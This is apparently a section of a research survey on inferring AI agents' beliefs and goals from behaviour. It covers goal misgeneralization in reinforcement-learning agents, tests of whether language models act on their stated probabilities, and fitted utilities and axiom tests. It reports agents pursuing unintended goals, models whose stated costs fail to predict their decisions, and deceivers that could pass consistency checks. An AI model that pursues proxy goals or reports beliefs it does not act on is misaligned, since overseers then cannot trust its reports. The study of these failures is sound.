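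A decision is counterfactually fair if members of one group would, on average, have done just as well had they belonged to another group. Suppose 70% of a group's members do well after some decision. The data contain no outcomes for the same people in the other group, so the agent may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have done well there. The fairness gap in its world model is then between −0.7 and 0.3. The range is always 1 wide and includes zero, so the observer can never establish that the agent considers its decision unfair, or that it considers the decision close to fair. Bellot and colleagues do find informative bounds for direct discrimination, which compares the effects of setting group membership while holding all other variables fixed.

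Behaviour reveals more about harm. Treatment B harms a patient, compared with A, if A would have worked and B doesn't. If E_A and E_B are the shares of patients for whom each treatment works, the share that B harms lies between

max(0, E_A − E_B) and min(E_A, 1 − E_B)

With 40% for A and 60% for B, the agent may believe that B harms anywhere from 0 to 40% of patients. Looking at blood pressure as well lowers the maximum to 20%, because B works for everyone with high blood pressure. (These limits follow from Bellot and colleagues' definition of harm. The formula printed in their theorem is different and appears to be a mistake, since it would put the harm at 100% when both treatments always work.)

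### Goal misgeneralization

Some years before these theorems, researchers built agents that did well in training but competently did the wrong thing in new situations. This is called goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it had a goal other than the one its designers rewarded.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the video game CoinRun. The only reward was for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent ignore it much less often. The researchers also trained another agent to find a yellow line in a maze. When it had to choose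 between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, a partner often showed it the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed the new partner, even though its observations included the penalties it was receiving, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to produce such failures, so the examples don't show how common the problem is.

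*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains how ordinary training can produce a policy that does badly in new situations. Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, scores run from 0 to 1, and the cheese is away from its usual corner in 1% of training mazes. If the mouse always goes to the corner, its J is at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best J may produce this policy. If the cheese is elsewhere in 95% of mazes after training, and the mouse scores 0.8 below the best in each of those, its J is then 0.76 below the best. The same problem arose in the example of the operator's warning light.

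Their remedy is to minimize the largest regret over all mazes, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible score. A policy that ignores the cheese has a regret of 0.8 in some mazes, so it is far from the best by this standard. Any policy within 0.01 of the best by this standard is also within 0.01 of the best average score for every mix of mazes. The guarantee holds only if designers can train the agent in the unusual mazes and the reward is correct there. In experiments, agents trained with methods that search for high-regret mazes misgeneralized less than agents trained on random mazes, though these methods didn't always prevent misgeneralization.

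### A false belief or a different goal?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains the coin example by noting that a model may draw incorrect general lessons from its training data. Such a lesson could be a false belief about where coins are or a goal unrelated to coins. Either description fits each failure, but the two predict different behaviour in some further test.

| Failure | As a false belief | As a different goal | Test |
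|---|---|---|---|
| Runs past the coin | The coin is at the end of the level | Move right | Start at the end, with the end visibly empty and the coin in view to the left |
| Follows the wrong partner | The partner knows the order | Follow the partner | Teach the agent the right order before the wrong partner arrives |
| Collects shields after all the monsters are gone | More monsters may come | Collect shields | Offer a shield or an apple when the agent can see that one step remains |
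| Asks for the value of 6 before adding 6 and 2 | "6" stands for an unknown number | Ask a question before answering | Reply that it is 7 |

The last two rows also come from Shah and colleagues. They trained an agent to collect apples, with shields to protect it from monsters, in episodes so short that monsters were almost always around. In longer episodes, the agent destroyed the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The question about 6 came from the language model Gopher, after ten example problems that each had two unknowns. When the user replied "6", Gopher gave the right answer, 8, which fits both descriptions. If the user replied "7", an answer of 9 would suggest that Gopher had treated 6 as an unknown, while an answer of 8 would suggest that it had asked only as a routine step.

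In a CoinRun test similar to the one in the table, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. An agent that expected the coin beside the wall should have stopped there. This favours "move right" as a description, although one could still say that the agent expected the coin to be further on. The agent's network had no memory, so it couldn't learn from not finding the coin, and a better test would therefore put all the evidence on one screen.

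The CoinRun agent contained something like a false belief. The critic, a part of the system that forecasts future reward during training, gave high forecasts at the end of a level whether or not the coin was there. But its forecasts were highest just before the wall, and the agent didn't stop there, so the critic's error doesn't explain the agent's behaviour.

In the case of the partner, the penalties are evidence against the agent's false belief that its partner is right. Suppose the agent thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that its partner is wrong, and a penalty is 20 times as likely if the partner is wrong. After three penalties, the odds are 8 to 1 that the partner is wrong. The agent kept following after repeated penalties, so this description requires it to be almost certain that its partner is right. It could be that certain, because its partners in training were always right. A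 more informative test would teach the agent the right order before pairing it with a wrong partner. In training, the agent could remember the order after its partner left, so it would no longer need the partner's help to earn rewards. If it still followed the wrong partner, that would suggest that following is its goal.

A more general test is to improve the agent's world model and change nothing else. If the failure goes away, a false belief is a better description than a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a biased reward model may instead get worse, because better predictions let it pursue the wrong goal more competently. False beliefs and wrong goals can be hard to separate in practice, though. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that correcting an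 agent's false beliefs about which targets it can reach also reduces goal misgeneralization, because the agent becomes less likely to favour problematic targets.

Some agents don't fit either description neatly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network from Langosco and colleagues that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. To predict its behaviour, one would have to attribute both goals to it and work out which one it pursues in each maze.

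Language models make the choice harder because we know neither their goals nor their beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts them with animals, whose drives we can guess fairly well and use to infer their beliefs. A third possibility is that a model has the right belief and fails to act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose it anyway.

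## Tests on language models

Asking a language model is the simplest way to find out what it believes, but the probability it gives that a patient has diabetes, for example, may have nothing to do with how it would diagnose the patient. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive the conditions a model's decisions must meet if its stated probabilities are the beliefs it acts on.

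### What a stated belief implies

The researchers give a model some evidence about a patient and ask for the probability p that the patient has a certain illness. They also give it the same evidence in a separate conversation, so that the stated number can't influence the decision, and ask it to diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. They know whether the patient had the illness.

They don't assume that the model maximizes expected utility exactly. A near-rational agent, in their sense, chooses the action probabilities q_a that maximize

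Σ_a q_a × (expected utility of a) − C(q)

where C is a convex penalty. The entropy bonus and the KL penalty are special cases, and so are most economic models of noisy choice. The utility can be any function of the action and the patient's true condition, but it can't depend on the evidence, because the trivial utility function would then let every model pass.

The evidence affects such an agent's choice only through p, so among patients with the same p, its decisions carry no information about who is ill. Suppose a model states 30% for 100 patients, diagnoses 20 of them and rules out the illness in the other 80. If 15 of the 20 are ill but only 15 of the 80, the model's decisions must use information that the stated 30% leaves out. The stated belief doesn't have to be accurate. If half of each group were ill, 30% would be wrong but could still be the model's actual belief.

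The decisions must also shift with p in the right direction. Let d_a be how much more action a is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is well. At belief p the agent does at least as well with its own action probabilities q as with the probabilities q′ that it would use at a higher belief p′, and at p′ the reverse holds. Adding the two inequalities cancels the penalties and leaves

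(p′ − p) Σ_a (q′_a − q_a) d_a ≥ 0

As the stated probability rises, the model must therefore move towards actions that are worth relatively more if the patient is ill. The researchers don't know the values d_a, so they check whether any set of values that aren't all equal makes this true throughout the data.

Yamin and colleagues prove that these two conditions, which they call sufficiency and monotonicity, are all that anyone can test in such data without assuming a utility function. If both hold, some near-rational agent with exactly the stated beliefs would produce the same pattern of statements, decisions and outcomes. (The proof allows a slightly wider class of penalties than the original definition.)

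Passing wouldn't prove that the model holds those beliefs. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could pass. A simple one could too. A model that halved every probability before stating it would do exactly as well as an honest one, because the conditions depend only on which patients get the same stated probability and on the order of those probabilities.

### Four medical tasks

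Two of the tasks, on structural heart disease and diabetes, use real patient records. The other two, on children with fever and crying infants, use probabilistic models that a paediatric expert built. Each task has 200 cases, with five repetitions. The researchers tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

All 16 combinations of model and task fail sufficiency. To see how much the failures matter, the researchers trained one predictor to guess who was ill from the stated probability alone and another from both the probability and the decision. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the squared error, averaged over the four tasks.

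| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Prediction clearly improved in only eight of the 16 cases, including all four for heart disease. In seven others the interval includes zero, and prediction got worse for DeepSeek R1 on crying infants. So the stated probabilities leave something out, but usually not much for the strongest models.

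Nine of the 16 cases are strictly monotone, meaning that whenever the decisions change between one range of stated probabilities and the next, they change in the right direction. Six more, including all four diabetes cases, are compatible with weak monotonicity. Weak monotonicity is easy to satisfy, since a model that made the same decision whatever probability it stated would satisfy it. Llama violates even weak monotonicity on the fever task.

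A belief should also stay the same when the prompt changes in a way that has no bearing on it. When the prompt said that the answer would be scored by squared error, the probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1 varied about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the original question. Llama's changed much more. Under a basic rule of probability, the chance of illness must equal the average of the chances after learning some further fact, weighted by how likely each version of that fact is. All the models had trouble with this rule. The models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, so a model can base its decisions on a probability that doesn't fit coherently with its others.

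### Inferring costs from decisions

If we accept the stated probabilities as beliefs, we can infer utilities from the decisions. Suppose a model is equally inclined to diagnose an illness and to rule it out when its stated probability of illness is 20%. We would infer that it treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, because 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. If its real belief at that point is 40%, the ratio is only 1.5, so any distortion in the stated belief also distorts the inferred utilities.

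*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates these costs for the same models and tasks, and adds a third cost for deferring. Random errors that moved the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical cost ratios by at most 2.5%. This check doesn't cover consistent distortions, such as halving every stated probability.

The best-fitting costs, combined with the stated beliefs, reproduce 61% of Llama's decisions, 73% of DeepSeek R1's, and 75% and 82% of GPT-5's with high and minimal reasoning, respectively. The costs the models reported when asked reproduce between 24% and 60%. The fitted costs have an advantage, since the researchers fitted them to these same decisions. Even so, an operator who relied on the costs GPT-5 reported would often predict the wrong decision.

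The follow-up also tests whether a model's beliefs can change without changing its costs. The researchers put the true probability of illness in the prompt. If this corrects the model's belief and leaves its costs alone, they can predict how much its decisions should improve. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of −0.26, so the prediction failed. The correlation rose to 0.75 when the researchers re-estimated the costs from the new decisions. Seeing an explicit probability had made the models act as if deferring had become more costly.

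Instructions about costs came closer to changing only one part of the description. When the prompt specified the costs to use, the correlation between calculated and actual improvements was 0.56, rising to 0.91 when the costs were re-estimated. The models usually moved towards the specified costs, but often fell short or overshot, and sometimes moved the wrong way. The higher correlations show that a description with beliefs and costs can fit the new decisions, but they don't help predict those decisions in advance.

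### Utilities fitted to preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, look for utilities that apply across all subjects. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², so

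P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and each variance is 0.5, the model picks x about 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. The largest models had cyclic preferences in less than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes, weighted by probability. This held even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should be an average over the possible Democratic winners. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

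Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems emerge as models grow, and that some of these values are disturbing. They calculate that GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object in *Incoherent Values?* that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that real values should extend to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write three worse and three better versions of each, which GPT-5.5 and human reviewers checked. Then they compared all seven versions with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each. As the versions get better, the share of comparisons they win should never fall.

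Across 16 model configurations, including GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, an average of 59.5% of the sequences passed. The pass rate ranged from 10.1% for a model with only pretraining to 80.1% for Opus 4.6 with reasoning. The models still picked the better of two versions of the same outcome 97% of the time when they compared them directly.

Larger models didn't reliably score higher. Without reasoning, the small, medium and large versions of GPT-5.4 scored 25%, 54% and 41%. Reasoning raised these scores to 58%, 74% and 59%, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 80% to 71%.

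This test fails a whole sequence for a single small dip, though most sequences rose overall. It also passes sequences that stay flat, and Opus 4.6's were notably flat, so its high score may partly reflect choices that hardly responded to the improvements. The results conflict less with the rarity of cycles than they seem to, because three outcomes drawn at random from 500 usually differ a lot, while neighbouring versions of one outcome differ only a little. A noisy ranking is most likely to go wrong on such small differences. A fitted utility may therefore be a fair guide to choices between very different outcomes but a poor one when the outcomes are similar.

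### Tests of the axioms

Economists can test shoppers' choices for consistency without fitting a particular utility function. Andrews describes an early example from 2023, in which Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide budgets between two goods. They scored its choices by how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove every contradiction. The agent that contradicted itself over tea and coffee would score 0.67, because each week's rejected order cost $6 out of a budget of $9. GPT-3.5 averaged more than 0.997, better than people in similar experiments. The researchers showed that their test was sensitive enough for their purposes, but it used only two goods and relatively few budgets, and Andrews suggests that richer settings may be more demanding. Andrews found no study that tested language models against Echenique and Saito's axiom, which checks beliefs and utilities together.

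In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had 12 models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, choose between investments with stated average returns and risks. The models had to answer immediately, without reasoning. None preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and their rankings were almost always transitive. All were risk averse, to different degrees.

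The models' choices still depended on how the options were presented. When the two investments were identical, several models, including Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemma 4, nearly always picked the same label. Adding a clearly worse third option often changed how strongly a model preferred one of the original two. Buchanan and Foster point out that a preference between identical investments is harmless. But when two different options are nearly equally good, their order on the page can determine which one the model picks. Buchanan and Foster's estimates, like those of Mazeika and colleagues, average over both orders, so they describe a model's general tendency better than its answer to a question asked once.

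In Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues' *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models that reasoned before answering satisfied von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms more often than models that didn't. The researchers studied one reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, in detail. When it knew the odds, it chose almost exactly by average winnings. But it strongly preferred a bet with known 50–50 odds to one with unknown odds and the same prize. An agent that does this whichever side of the unknown bet it is offered would have to give each side less than a 50% chance, which is impossible because the two chances must add up to 100%.

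The model's attitude to risk also changed easily. After a prompt describing even mild fear, it never gambled. This can be represented as a different utility function for each prompt, but then the model's choices under one prompt are little help in predicting its choices under another. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that the results of revealed-preference tests depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject.

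### When the model misreads the options

All these tests assume the model chooses from the options the researcher had in mind. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, drop this assumption. In their theory, a model turns the menu S into an unobservable interpreted menu I(S) and chooses the option it ranks highest from I(S). Someone who asks for the best economics paper on polarization may get one from a political science journal, because the model interprets "economics" more broadly than they meant it.

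Suppose an assistant that orders lunch prefers soup to salad and salad to pizza, but reads "soup" as salad, "salad" as pizza, and "pizza" as soup.

| Menu | What the assistant reads | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | Salad |
| Salad | Pizza | Pizza |
| Pizza | Soup | Soup |
| Soup, salad | Salad, pizza | Salad |
| Salad, pizza | Pizza, soup | Soup |
| Soup, pizza | Salad, soup | Soup |
| All three | All three | Soup |

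Someone who saw only the fourth row would conclude that the assistant prefers salad to soup, when it actually prefers soup. In the fifth row it orders something that isn't on the menu.

Kops and Tsakas's basic assumption is that adding items to a menu never removes anything from the interpreted menu. If the assistant orders salad from a short menu and soup from a longer one that includes everything on the short one, it must have had salad in mind both times, so it prefers soup to salad. The choices fit some preference and some interpretation of this kind exactly when the preferences inferred this way form no cycle.

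The preference may still be impossible to identify. An assistant that orders soup from every menu may like soup best, or it may read every menu as listing only soup, in which case its preferences could be anything. A person who likes soup best could be happy with every order even if the assistant's preferences differ from their own.

To rule this out, Kops and Tsakas require that one interpreted menu contains another only if the original menus are related in the same way. They prove that the agent can then misread menus only by swapping names consistently, as in the table. Offering one item at a time reveals the swaps, and the remaining choices reveal the whole preference. The weak axiom of revealed preference says that an agent that picks x when y is available never picks y when x is available. If the choices also satisfy this axiom, they fit a model in which the agent reads every menu correctly.

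The theory treats a menu as a set, so it predicts the same choice whatever order the items come in. When the options are close, many of Buchanan and Foster's models choose differently depending on the order. Kops and Tsakas suggest extending the theory to choices that vary at random. But a bias towards the first item isn't random, so an observer would also have to include the order of the items in the description of the menu.
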